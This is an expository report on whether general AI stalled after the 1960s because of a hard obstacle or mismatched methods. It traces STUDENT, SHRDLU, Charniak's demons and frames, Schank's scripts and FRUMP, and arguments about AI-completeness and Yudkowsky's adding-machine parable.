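# Did general AI stall after the 1960s because of a hard obstacle or because of the wrong methods?

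## What had stalled, and what would explain it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. The name comes from a 1955 proposal in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They started from the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, once someone had described it precisely enough. Over the next fifteen years or so, researchers wrote programs that proved theorems, solved calculus problems and answered school algebra questions typed in English. Then, by many accounts, progress toward the original aim stopped.

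That aim was general AI, meaning a system that can handle the range of problems a person can, rather than just one task. Stories for small children became a favourite measure of how far away it was. Understanding a story here means answering questions whose answers the story does not state, such as why a character said something. According to American Heritage, by the 1970s nobody had come close to writing a program that could understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old, although Eugene Charniak had devoted a doctoral thesis at MIT to the attempt.

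### What the early programs did

Slagle's *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (1961) presented SAINT, a program that found integrals using heuristics, or rules of thumb that often work but aren't guaranteed to. Minsky, who supervised Slagle's thesis, recalled in Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense* that SAINT did well enough to earn an A in MIT's first-year calculus course, as long as the problems were written in symbols, without words.

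Bobrow (1964), in *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, took on the words. His program STUDENT accepted a restricted form of English, broke the text into simple sentences, turned those into equations and solved the equations. In one of its problems, Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father, Bill's father will in two years be three times as old as Bill, and the three ages add up to 92. With B, F and U for the ages of Bill, his father and the uncle, the sentences become

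U = 2F, F + 2 = 3(B + 2), B + F + U = 92,

and Bill is 8. If the equations did not suffice, STUDENT could draw on a small store of general facts (distance equals speed times time, for instance) or print a request for more information.

Bobrow chose algebra partly because it made the language easier to deal with. He knew in advance that equations were a good way to store what the sentences said and that standard procedures would extract the answer. He also used a modest definition of understanding, under which a computer understands a subset of English if it accepts sentences from that subset and answers questions from the information in them. STUDENT met this definition, but it could do nothing with sentences that had other kinds of meaning. Minsky recalled that attempts to improve on it failed, because such programs had too little information about how people use everyday language.

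*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes SHRDLU, the most impressive of these systems. A person typed ordinary English to it about a scene of toy blocks and a simple robot with one hand and one eye. SHRDLU carried out commands, answered questions about the scene and its own earlier actions, and asked for clarification when it could not work out what a sentence meant. Winograd believed that a computer cannot deal reasonably with language unless it has knowledge of the subject being discussed, so he gave SHRDLU a detailed model of the blocks, but nothing comparable for birthdays, shops or other people.

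The roboticist Rodney Brooks explains in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* that early computers had very few ways to take in data from sensors or control machinery, which pushed researchers toward games, mathematics and typed sentences. They expected work on these subjects, and on toy blocks, to lead to progress on problems that would matter for human-level intelligence.

### What people predicted from them

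Some of those researchers predicted what would come next. In a talk given in November 1957 and published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), Herbert Simon said that in a "visible future" the problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, points out that Simon put no date on this. Simon did predict that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the reigning champion in 1997, forty years after the talk.

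In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of any work a man can do. The prediction is less extreme in context. As Muehlhauser shows, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". The most famous prediction is probably worthless as evidence. In *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and a researcher who had spent time with Darrach complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

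In a 1972 survey, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. Of these, 27 per cent chose twenty years or less, 32 per cent twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent more than fifty. So a majority expected such machines by 2022, but only about a quarter shared anything like Simon's optimism.

### The complaint that progress stopped

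Minsky is the main source on the stall, but an awkward one, because he had made some of the predictions and supervised some of the programs. In *Smart Machines*, Minsky (1996) dated the slowdown to the late 1970s rather than the end of the 1960s. He wrote that theoretical progress began to slow then, even as applications spread through many fields. Each program served a single purpose. Chess programs could not recognise printed letters, letter-recognition programs could not prove theorems, and nobody had a good idea of how to combine them. By his account, there were thousands of specialised programs by 1980, but none could do the kinds of things a typical five-year-old can.

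Minsky grew blunter with age, telling an audience at Boston University that AI "has been brain-dead since the 1970s" and accusing researchers of giving up on the thinking machine, according to Wired News' *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003). Techdirt's *Minsky Blasts Modern AI Research* (2003) reported that some of the researchers he criticized felt a bit insulted.

Eleven years earlier, in *Future of AI Technology*, Minsky (1992) had been more careful. He noted the common complaint that AI moved quickly at first and slowly afterwards, and found it funny because people had been saying so for as long as he could remember. Good new systems, he said, appeared every year for recognising patterns, supervising industrial processes and doing other expert jobs. He thought progress was slow in areas like understanding ordinary language because computers had no access to what common words mean.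 For example, you can pull something with a string but not push it, and you can tie a package or fly a kite with string, but you cannot eat it. A young child could add a hundred more such facts in a few minutes, but no computer had access to any of them.

Minsky used the example again in a January 2011 interview, published by Web of Stories as *Why can't machines do things that babies can?* He still knew of no program that understood, in any deep sense, why you can pull something with a string but not push it. This repetition is better evidence of a stall than the complaints are, because the question stayed the same over nineteen years. But it was one man's informal check, using an example he had picked to show what programs lacked.

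Progress stalled on the general aim of AI, and within it on coping with everyday language and situations, but the field as a whole did not stagnate. Moses, in *Symbolic Integration*, reported that his program SIN took under a second to solve most of the problems SAINT had attempted, and Minsky says that SAINT's descendants eventually outdid any human at this work and led to commercial products such as Mathematica. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence tragedies* (2008) calls AI "a tale of failure" by its founders' standards but describes much more success in single domains such as chess.

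People disagree about whether researchers kept pursuing that aim. Minsky said he could find only about a dozen people in the world working on the everyday abilities of children, against perhaps a hundred thousand writing specialised programs. Brooks argued in 2018 that general intelligence had always been researchers' goal, however narrow their results looked, and that their lack of success shows "it is a very hard goal". The two accounts are partly compatible, since a researcher can want general intelligence and still spend a career on narrow problems. But they support different conclusions, because decades of failure would be some evidence that the problem is hard in itself if thousands of people had worked on it, and very little if only a dozen had.

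### Obstacle or method

In this report, a hard obstacle is a difficulty in the problem itself that any method would have to overcome or that no method could. A method-problem mismatch is a failure caused by a method unsuited to the structure of the problem, where another method, already available or still to be found, would work. Switching methods should have different results under the two explanations. If there is a hard obstacle, the switch should not help by itself, and the new program should get stuck at the same place or succeed only by meeting the requirement that the old one could not meet. If there is a mismatch, the right change of method should remove the difficulty.

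Minsky's own laboratory ran a small version of this test in the 1960s, when he and Seymour Papert were building a robot with a camera and a hand. One researcher had the program look for the edges of objects, which failed when edges were hidden, faint or only decorative. Another had it look for surfaces by their texture and shading, which also worked only some of the time. Combining several methods made the robot more robust, but Minsky wrote that neither it nor its successors were ever really reliable. Someone who blames a hard obstacle and someone who blames mismatched methods could each cite this result, because changing the method helped but didn't make the robot reliable.

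The test is also more informative when a new method succeeds than when it fails, because a failure always leaves other methods untried. Even a success refutes only the claim that nothing could work, and leaves open whether the method had to overcome a real difficulty. Nor can the success be credited to the method unless other conditions stayed the same, since a far bigger computer or far more data could explain it instead.

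The methods fall into two broad families. Symbolic programs apply explicit rules to structures that programmers designed to represent things and facts. In STUDENT, for example, Bobrow used equations to represent sentences, and his rules turned "twice" into multiplication by two. Symbolic programs tend to be brittle, meaning that they fail abruptly on cases slightly outside those they were built for.

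In statistical learning, the researcher picks a formula with many adjustable numbers instead of writing rules for the task, and a computer fits the numbers to data until the formula predicts well. A neural network is such a formula, made of many simple units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. The weights are the numbers to be fitted. The idea is as old as AI. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) describes the perceptron, an early network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in the late 1950s. It learned to sort punched cards into left and right in fifty attempts, correcting itself after its mistakes. Language models, which are now large neural networks, are statistical models that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers compare systems with each other and with people using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with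 a scoring rule. Bobrow's school algebra problems could have become a benchmark, since he could compare STUDENT's performance on them with a person's.

People have proposed several explanations for the stall:

- Limits of computation: some problems take more steps than any computer could carry out, or have no general solution procedure at all, and general intelligence may require solving such problems.
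- Missing common sense: programs lacked the everyday knowledge of objects, people and purposes that speakers assume and rarely state.
- Unsuitable methods: researchers used techniques that did not fit the problems, a view Minsky developed into a matrix matching methods to kinds of problem.
- Too little computing power and data: workable methods existed or were within reach, but the machines were too small and the examples too few for anyone to see it.
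- Lost funding: sponsors withdrew, and researchers retreated to narrow applications that somebody would pay for.

A proven limit of computation would be a hard obstacle in the strictest sense, and unsuitable methods are a mismatch by definition. Common sense could be either, depending on whether researchers could find a method that supplies the knowledge. A shortage of computing power would have looked like an obstacle to a researcher in 1970, because no method that depended on a bigger machine could have shown its worth, but it would have stopped looking like one as machines grew. Although the Dartmouth proposers accepted that computers might be too slow and too small, they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had.

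### Why money does not explain it

The funding story has a good deal of truth in it. ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began to fund several AI laboratories generously around 1963. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was likely soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation. Britain cut its support after the Lighthill report of 1973. Toosi and colleagues recount that ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, started to ask for timelines and deliverables. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson as saying that during the same decade the field changed its focus "from developing general problem-solving systems to developing expert programs". These expert systems held a specialist's rules for one narrow job. If Minsky's figure of a dozen people is even roughly right, progress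 on the general problem would have been slow whatever kind of problem it was.

But the funding cuts came too late to be the root cause. The translation programs failed while they had funding, and lost it because they had failed. Funding later returned, and Nilsson calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". By 1986 one expert system, R1, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring computer orders, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Most of that money paid for narrow products, so the boom is a poor test of what funding could do for general AI.

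Japan's Fifth Generation project is a better example. In 1981 the government announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and Toosi and colleagues put the investment at more than $1.3 billion. According to The New York Review of Books, the planners hoped for machines that would quickly draw inferences from large amounts of stored knowledge. Minsky's remarks about string appeared in Toshiba's technical journal in July 1992, when the ten years were up.

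Nilsson's reason for the retreat to expert systems also counts against lost funding as the explanation for the stall. He said one cause was that building general, intelligent systems was "very hard". If so, the retreat was at least partly a result of the difficulty and cannot explain it. Lost funding may explain how long researchers took to return to the general problem, but it does not explain why Minsky's group tried and failed to extend STUDENT beyond algebra. Bobrow had written STUDENT with ARPA's support in the years when ARPA's funding was generous.

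## Why a children's story defeated early programs

STUDENT could work with a small store of facts because a school algebra problem states nearly everything needed to solve it. A children's story leaves out most of what is needed to understand it, and readers supply the rest themselves. In *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*, Charniak (1972) asked how a program might do the same.

### Janet, Jack and the paints

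One of his examples is two sentences long. Janet wants Jack's paints. She looks at the picture he is painting and says, "Those paints make your picture look funny." Why did she say that?

Most people would answer that Janet hopes Jack will give up the paints, although the story doesn't say so. A program that had only the words to go on would need at least these facts:

- People paint pictures with paints, so "those paints" are the ones Jack is using, which are also the ones Janet wants.
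- The paints belong to Jack, so Janet can't properly have them unless he lets her.
- Someone who wants another person's things may try to talk the owner into giving them up.
- Paints affect how a picture looks.
- A person who is painting a picture usually wants it to look good.
- "Funny" here means odd or wrong rather than amusing, so the remark is a criticism.
- People value a thing less if they think it is spoiling their work, and they part more easily with things they don't value.
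- Jack can hear Janet and may believe her.
- People sometimes say things for the effect on the listener, whether or not they believe them.

The program must then combine these. Jack wants his picture to look good, and Janet tells him that the paints are spoiling it. If he believes her, he will want them less and may let her have them. Janet already wanted the paints, so she had a motive for saying this.

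This is only the most likely answer, since Janet may also think the picture looks funny. The answer depends on the opening sentence. If the story had begun by saying that Janet wanted Jack to win a painting competition, the same remark would be friendly advice. A program therefore could not find the answer by analysing the remark more closely.

Experiments suggest that people routinely combine what they read with what they already know. Young (1978) reviewed several of these experiments in *Text Understanding* and observed that "humans are still the only good text understanders". In one experiment, some people heard that three turtles rested beside a floating log and a fish swam beneath them, while others heard that the turtles rested on the log. The experimenters then presented the sentence with "it" in place of "them", so that the fish swam beneath the log. People who had heard "beside"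 could tell the difference, but those who had heard "on" could not, presumably because a fish that swims under a log also swims under the turtles on top of it. They seem to have remembered the scene rather than the sentence. The psychologist Walter Kintsch found that people recalled stated and implied facts somewhat differently straight after reading, but could not tell them apart twenty minutes later.

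### Base routines and demons

Charniak wanted a program to do much of this work while it read, before anyone asked a question. His model had two kinds of routine. Meyer (1972), in *Infants in Children Stories*, who applied the model to stories about babies, explains that "base routines" correspond to general knowledge of the world and "demons" to knowledge of the context. The process runs as follows:

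1. The program translates each sentence into an internal form, a structure of symbols that records what happened and to whom.
2. When a topic such as a piggy bank comes up, the program runs the base routine for that topic.
3. The base routine sets up demons. Each demon has a pattern and stays inactive until a later sentence matches it.
4. When a sentence matches, the demon adds statements to the program's database about what the sentence means in this context.
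5. The program uses the database to answer questions.

Charniak's standard example is the sentence "There was no sound," which means little on its own. If a child has just shaken a piggy bank, it means the bank is empty, and a demon set up by the piggy-bank routine would add that fact.

A demon for Janet and Jack could work the same way. Once the program had recorded that Janet wanted Jack's paints, it could set up a demon to be triggered if she criticised the paints to Jack. The demon would then record that she had made the remark to get the paints. The program would answer correctly, but mainly because a programmer had already done the reasoning and stored the result. If Janet had instead offered Jack her new crayons in exchange for the paints, the program would have needed a different demon.

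The model proposed in Charniak's thesis divided the job into turning English into an internal form and reasoning about the result. He called this division "somewhat unrealistic", but he concentrated on the reasoning. So even a perfect set of demons would have covered only part of what a story-reading program had to do.

Minsky, who supervised Charniak's thesis, later discussed the idea in the *Demons* section of *The Society of Mind*. In his example, Mary is going to Jack's party and wonders whether he would like a kite. Jane says that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. The "it" refers to the new kite, which Mary may not even have bought yet. To help a program work this out, any hint of a gift would set up one demon to look for the gift's return if the recipient rejected it, and another to look for a rejection if someone returned it. Minsky saw no simple solution to the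 problem of how easily a program should activate demons and how long they should stay active. With too few active, the program would be slow to work out what was happening, and with too many, false alarms would confuse it.

Charniak gave up on demons within three years. He explained why in *Organization and Inference in a Frame-Like System of Common Sense Knowledge* (1975), using the fact that umbrellas keep rain off people's heads. As a demon, this fact becomes a routine that activates when rain is possible, then waits for someone to get an umbrella. It works for a story in which it looks like rain and Jack gets his umbrella. With extra machinery, it also works if Jack hears a forecast of rain and goes to the closet, because the program can store the fact that people keep umbrellas there. But suppose Jack starts to worry when he notices everyone on the street carrying an umbrella. He is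 worried about rain, but the story never mentions it, so nothing activates the demon.

A programmer could add a second demon that went from umbrellas to rain. Charniak rejected this as ad hoc, because a person needs only one fact to understand both stories. He blamed "the theoretical machinery seemingly not being suited to the problem", which comes close to saying that the method was wrong for the problem.

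### Frames and the supermarket

His replacement was the frame, which he took from a 1974 paper by Minsky. In Charniak's version, a frame is a fixed collection of statements about one stereotyped topic, such as taking a bath or shopping at a supermarket. The statements contain variables, as in the supermarket frame's statement that SHOPPER obtains the use of BASKET. If a story says that Jack is going to the supermarket and then that the basket he took was the last one left, the program matches the sentence about the basket to this statement and fills in Jack as SHOPPER. It then infers from other statements in the frame that Jack is probably inside the supermarket and hasn't finished shopping.

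The program also keeps a separate record of each shopping trip, including how far the shopper has got, so it can detect when a story makes no sense. If Jack takes his groceries to the car and then gets a shopping cart, the order is wrong, and the program can ask the storyteller about it. Charniak saw no natural place to store such information in a system of independent demons. Frames also handled the umbrella example, because a frame for umbrellas could include their purpose, keeping rain off, and a program could use that to connect umbrellas with rain.

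Charniak then tested the design against stories in which something goes wrong. In one, Jack returns to his cart and finds that a prankster has put all his groceries on the floor. He puts them back in the cart and finishes shopping. A frame that only lists the steps of shopping in order can't explain why he put them back, because it includes the step of putting each item in the cart after picking it up but not the reason for that step.

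So he added a smaller frame for carrying things in a cart, which stated that a cart carries only the items in it. The supermarket frame referred to this frame wherever carts came up. Jack still wants to move his groceries, so he has to put them back in the cart. The same fact covers a story in which a wheel sticks and Jack gets a second cart, where the reader has to infer that he moved his groceries across. It even explains why Jack doesn't put a packet of gum in his cart when he picks it up at the checkout, since the gum is already where he needs to take it.

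These repairs lengthened Charniak's outline of supermarket shopping from twelve lines to twenty-one. He said that the revised outline still contained only a fraction of what people know about supermarkets and that many of its details were "clearly wrong". It was also a design on paper, written in ordinary English instead of the formal representation that a program would need.

### Scripts, SAM and FRUMP

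At Yale, the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson developed a similar idea independently, which they called scripts. *Using Explicit Semantic Models to Track Situations* describes a script as common-sense knowledge of a sequence of causally related events. Scripts divide the events into scenes and have slots for the roles that participants fill. The best-known example is the restaurant script, which goes roughly like this:

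- Roles: customer, waiter, cook, cashier.
- Objects: tables, menu, food, bill, money.
- Starting conditions: the customer is hungry and has money.
- Scenes, in order: entering, ordering, eating, paying and leaving.

Suppose a story says only that Ann went to a restaurant, ordered fish, paid and went home. The word "restaurant" calls up the script. The program puts Ann in the customer slot and the fish in the food slot, then matches ordering and paying to their scenes. In the script, eating comes between those scenes, so the program infers that Ann ate the fish, and it can add that a waiter probably brought it. The philosopher John Searle later targeted Schank's programs when he argued that a machine could answer questions about such stories without understanding anything.

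SAM, a Yale program of the 1970s, used scripts to connect the events in a news story and infer what the story left out. It translated the text into conceptual dependency, Schank's notation for breaking sentence meanings into a small set of basic actions. Two sentences with different wording could then match the same line of a script.

FRUMP, described in *Skimming Stories in Real Time* (DeJong, 1979), aimed for broader range but less depth. It took stories straight from the United Press International news wire and produced summaries in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. It routinely worked on articles that were new to both the program and its programmers, and it could process them faster than they arrived.

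FRUMP was fast because it skimmed. Each of its "sketchy scripts" covered one kind of situation and listed only the most important events likely to happen in it. Earlier programs usually analysed a sentence's grammar and meaning first, then passed the result to a separate part for reasoning. FRUMP combined these steps by using the active script to predict what the article might report next, then looking for a reading of the words that fitted the prediction. This is much easier than working out the full meaning of an arbitrary sentence, so FRUMP did not need a powerful parser (the part of a program that analyses sentences).

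This was an impressive result for 1979, but it did not bring programs much closer to answering the question about Janet. A summary of a disaster report can leave out why a survivor made a remark, but the remark is the point of Janet's story. DeJong also identified kinds of article that sketchy scripts could not handle, including arguments and emotional appeals. An argument has no standard sequence of events for a script to predict.

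### Obstacles in the story or in the programs

Researchers kept running into three problems: choosing which knowledge applied, handling stories that departed from the usual course of events, and writing new knowledge by hand for every topic.

Charniak's rule for choosing a frame was that a key concept in the story would activate it. He immediately conceded that this was "much too simple minded". A description of a city block might mention a supermarket, a bank, a tailor and a shoe repair shop, and a program that followed the rule would prepare for shopping, banking, a fitting and a shoe repair. Charniak also accepted that frames were open to an objection already made against demons. With so many demons active at once, a program would struggle to find the ones that applied, and frames would have the same trouble because they would contain just as many statements.

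DeJong called choosing a script a major problem for programs like FRUMP. Nobody can predict most news stories, so the program has to choose a script from the text itself, and the choice must not become much slower as programmers add scripts. FRUMP chose a script when an article referred to the situation explicitly, when a script already in use led to a related one, or when an event in the article identified the script it belonged to. DeJong considered this a general solution for FRUMP's purposes, which were limited to finding the main points of news stories. Even so, his thesis has a section on scripts activated by mistake and a table of which scripts FRUMP confused with which.

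Even a program with the right knowledge also has to choose which inferences to draw. Charniak pointed to a program by Charles Rieger that, given a sentence saying Jack told Mary that Bill wants a book, would infer that Mary now knows this, that Bill might get himself a book, that the speaker may want Mary to give Bill one, and so on. Each inference is reasonable, but a program that drew all of them for every sentence would soon have far too many.

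Charniak suggested that a program should record an inference from a frame only if the inference served two purposes. For example, if Jack is going to Bill's birthday party, thinks Bill would like a kite, and goes to a store, the program records the prediction that Jack will own a kite. This prediction fits the birthday frame, because Jack needs a present, and also the store frame, because people go to stores to buy things. Charniak thought this was a fairly strong rule, but he expected the list of purposes to grow and was unsure what would count as a counterexample.

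Finding relevant knowledge looks like a hard obstacle, because it remained difficult when researchers changed their methods. Some forty years after Charniak's thesis, Diakidoy, Kakas and colleagues, in *Narrative Text Comprehension*, still listed it as something a story program must do, and noted that human readers activate only a small part of what they know. This evidence is limited, however, because demons, frames and scripts all belong to one family of methods, in which programmers divide knowledge into separate pieces and the program has to fetch the right ones. Any method would have to apply the right knowledge to Janet's remark, but not necessarily by choosing a frame. Philosophers discuss a general version of this difficulty as the frame problem, whose name has nothing to do with Minsky's frames.

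Stories that depart from the script are better evidence that the method was poor. The prankster caused trouble because the steps of shopping were stored without their purposes, and Charniak could fix this without writing anything about pranksters. That is what one would expect if the method didn't suit the task, though he had made up the stories himself and was working on paper.

Diakidoy and colleagues dealt with a harder kind of departure, in which the reader has to take back a conclusion. In their story, a hunter called Papa Joe aims at a turkey and pulls the trigger. Readers assume that he has shot it, until he opens the gun and finds it empty. The researchers gave their program a rule that pulling the trigger normally fires the gun, and a stronger rule that an unloaded gun does not fire, so the program withdraws its conclusion that the turkey is dead. Joe then loads the gun and pulls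 the trigger again, but a bird nearby goes on chirping. The program can infer that there was no noise, and so the gun again failed to fire.

This improves on a fixed script. But like Charniak, the researchers assumed that something else had already translated the English, and their sample representation contained eight hand-written rules for the story's ending alone, one of which applied only to this story. Their method let a program revise its conclusions, but only if someone had already given it the facts that called for the revision.

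The remaining problem was the labour of writing knowledge by hand. Meyer needed a 72-page memo to extend Charniak's model to a single new topic, infants. In *Information extraction as a stepping stone toward story understanding*, Riloff (1999) found that the work of Schank, Abelson and their successors typically relied on "enormous amounts of manual knowledge engineering". Understanding the story seems to require a great deal of knowledge, because Janet's remark can't be explained without it, but it doesn't require programmers to write all that knowledge down. Children learn about paints and selfish friends without being given a list, so hand-coding looks like a poor choice of method, though nobody in the 1970s had a working alternative. The largest later attempt, Cyc, used even more people to write facts by hand.

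DeJong doubted that more of the same work would have been enough. He wrote that most earlier language programs could handle few inputs beyond the examples they were built for, and some worked on only one or two sentences. Their developers claimed or implied that a practical system needed only more vocabulary and perhaps more knowledge, but nobody had ever extended a program that far. He concluded that the obstacle was "a theoretical rather than a practical problem" and redesigned the program instead of enlarging it. FRUMP partly supports his conclusion, since the new design handled a much broader range of real text than earlier programs had. But it did so by skimming, and every new kind of situation still needed a script.

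## Intelligence named as the obstacle

DeJong concluded that the early story programs lacked a theory. A more common explanation is that they lacked intelligence, and that AI got stuck because intelligence is hard. People who say this may mean any of three things:

- Intelligence is a single ingredient that no program has had so far.
- Tasks such as story comprehension are AI-complete, meaning that only a machine with general intelligence could do them, so none of them falls before all of them do.
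- "Intelligence" is just a word for whatever nobody can yet mechanise, so the obstacle moves whenever a program solves a task.

If the word is only a label, there is no ingredient for it to name, so nobody can consistently hold all three.

### A single missing ingredient

The best evidence for a general ingredient of intelligence is the breadth of human abilities. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that more or less the same genes produced the brains of people who chipped handaxes and people who designed nuclear reactors. Bees build hives but can't build dams. If every task needed its own mechanism, people would have had to evolve a brain area for reactors before building one. So something in the brain must work for many tasks.

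Intelligence could have many parts. A carpenter with forty tools can make things that nobody had in mind when the tools were designed. Minsky thought the brain was like this, with hundreds of parts doing different jobs, and concluded that intelligence had "no special, magical trick" behind it.

If there is such an ingredient, playing chess doesn't require it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion, could only play chess, and its programmers could explain every part of it because they had written it by hand. Translation programs also became useful without becoming generally intelligent. Understanding stories is more likely to require the ingredient, but saying that a program can't explain Janet's remark because it lacks intelligence only restates the failure. Researchers learned more from Charniak's umbrella example because it showed which inference the program missed and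 why.

The supplement compares such explanations to vitalism, the belief that living things contain something beyond physics and chemistry. As late as 1903, Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to a "vital principle". Biologists eventually explained life through many chemical mechanisms, none of which was the vital principle.

### AI-complete tasks

Lee (2003) explains in *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* that "AI-complete" is a pun on NP-complete, a term from the theory of computation. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in this class is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them.

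Computer scientists can prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how the translation works. Nobody has shown how to turn a calculus problem or a visual scene into a question about Janet and Jack. The case for calling language AI-complete is an informal argument:

1. Ordinary sentences are ambiguous, and a machine that uses language has to find the intended meaning.
2. Finding it may require any piece of knowledge about the world.
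3. A machine that had all this knowledge, and could apply the right piece at the right time, could handle the range of problems a person can.
4. So only a machine with general intelligence could use language as people do.

Lee supports the first two steps with a 1985 advertisement for "a computer that understands you like your mother". The phrase could mean that the computer understands you as well as your mother does, that it understands you as well as it understands your mother, or that it understands that you like your mother. People pick the first meaning because they know what advertisements are for. Similarly, in "Copy the local patient files to disk", either the patients or the files could be local. A French translator has to decide which, because the two meanings require different word orders.

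The weak point is the second step. A sentence may require any piece of knowledge, but most sentences don't require much, and a program can often choose correctly without understanding the subject. Lee's example is speech recognition. Given a sound *a*, the program looks for the sentence *s* that maximises

P(a | s) × P(s),

where the first term is the probability of that sound if someone said the sentence, and the second is the probability of the sentence itself. "You like your mother" and "your lie cured mother" sound alike, so the first term hardly separates them. The second term does, because the program has estimated from tens of millions of words or more which sequences are likely. It doesn't need to know anything about mothers. When Lee was writing, companies were already selling programs that transcribed continuous speech with a large vocabulary.

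If the AI-complete claim is right, machines should master the tasks that need general intelligence at about the same time, and a machine that can do one should need little extra work to do the others. Machines can master other tasks at any time, so the chess result fits the claim. Translation is harder to reconcile with it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, a 2021 paper by Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists translating between hundreds of languages with chess and Go among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Holding a conversation was still among the hardest. If translation and conversation are both AI-complete, machines should not have become so much better at one than the other.

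A defender could reply that translation programs had not done the whole task, because they still made mistakes when a sentence depended on unusual knowledge. This is fair, but if people give this reply every time a program succeeds, the claim can't be tested. Anyone who calls translation AI-complete should say in advance what counts as solving it, such as matching a professional translator on any text. That standard makes the claim much more plausible. But the claim is then consistent with programs doing most of each task separately, and it doesn't explain why story programs had made so little progress.

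Language models are better evidence for the claim, because a single model can translate, converse and answer questions about stories. These abilities arrived more or less together, but the models learned all of them from the same text by the same method, which could explain the timing even if none of the tasks requires general intelligence.

### A word for what nobody understands

Minsky suggested in 1961 that "intelligence" means little more than a collection of performances that people respect but do not understand. He compared it with "depth" in mathematics, where a proof seems trivial once someone really understands it. On this view, people think chess requires intelligence until they see how a program plays it, and then decide it was only calculation, a pattern known as the AI effect.

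The AI effect could make a productive field look stalled, since each success would stop counting as intelligence. This fits the history of chess fairly well, and translation to some extent. But people may have had a good reason to change their minds about chess. They had assumed that a machine would need broad abilities to play well, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't.

Story comprehension doesn't fit the pattern of tasks that stopped counting as signs of intelligence once a program mastered them. Janet's remark posed the same problem for programs in 1990 as in 1972. If "intelligence" is only a label, then saying that AI stalled because intelligence is hard only restates that researchers had not solved certain problems, and doesn't explain why their programs failed.

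Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, objected to a related idea, that creativity comes from a magical gift. He argued that people's inability to explain creativity now doesn't show that nobody ever could. He also asked whether STUDENT, the algebra program, understood the words in its problems. It treated "is" as usually meaning "equals". It detected that "Bill's father's uncle" resembled "Bill's father", without working out what the longer phrase meant. Minsky thought the interesting question was whether STUDENT used tricks to avoid real meanings, or whether what people call meanings "really are just clever bags of tricks".

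Minsky used the number three to argue for the second possibility. You can recognise three things by counting them or by matching them one to one with a standard set of three. Neither method is the real meaning of "three", and a person who gets stuck with one can switch to the other. He thought a machine limited to one way of dealing with numbers could not understand what a number is.

### The parable of the adding machines

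Yudkowsky also used arithmetic to explain what had gone wrong in AI, but drew a different lesson. In his parable *Artificial Addition* (Yudkowsky, 2007), people can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators are lookup tables of facts that experts type in, such as Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen. The tables only cover numbers up to a hundred, so asking for two hundred plus two hundred produces an error message. There are calculators for narrow ranges of numbers, but no "Artificial General Arithmetician", and the best experts think it will take at least a century to build one that can add as well as a twelve-year-old.

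The inhabitants have twelve ideas about what is wrong. Yudkowsky leaves the reader to identify most of the targets, which are easy to recognise:

| What they say about adding machines | The argument about AI |
|---|---|
| What "twenty-one plus" equals depends on what comes next, so store enough facts to cover what everyone knows | A big enough store of facts will produce common sense |
| Experts can't type in all the facts, so a machine must learn them from sets of apples | A machine should learn from experience, as a child does |
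| A machine that understood language could collect sums from the Web | Programs can acquire knowledge by reading |
| Nobody knows what arithmetic is, and people probably never will | Intelligence is too hard for humans to understand |
| Develop an arithmetician as nature did, by evolution | Evolve intelligence instead of designing it |
| Make arithmetic emerge from the bottom up | Intelligence will emerge from simple parts interacting |
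| Wait for a calculator as powerful as a brain, due one morning in April 2031 | The only thing missing is computing power |
| Scan a brain and simulate the circuits that add | Copy the brain neuron by neuron |
| Train neural networks, without knowing how they add | Train neural networks, without knowing how they think |
| Gödel's theorem shows that no formal system can capture arithmetic, so brains must use quantum physics | Gödel's theorem shows that minds do something no computer can |
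| If arithmetic were simple enough to put in a computer, people couldn't count high enough to build computers | If the brain were simple enough to understand, people would be too simple to understand it |
| A machine with rules for adding Chinese number words would contain no real numbers | Searle's argument that following rules is not understanding |

They all miss that numbers have internal structure. A table covering every pair of numbers from zero to a hundred needs 10,201 entries and still can't handle 101. Anyone who writes numbers as digits can add numbers of any length using only the hundred sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying. The calculators can't do this because they treat "thirty-seven" as a label with no internal structure.

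Yudkowsky drew two morals. The first is that the machines could play back facts people had given them but could not generate new ones. The second is that the researchers tried to get around their confusion instead of clearing it up. Some said that arithmetic would emerge and others that nobody could ever understand it, but none admitted that they lacked an insight somebody could have. Yudkowsky wrote, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't," and compared their proposals to shooting blindfolded at a distant target.

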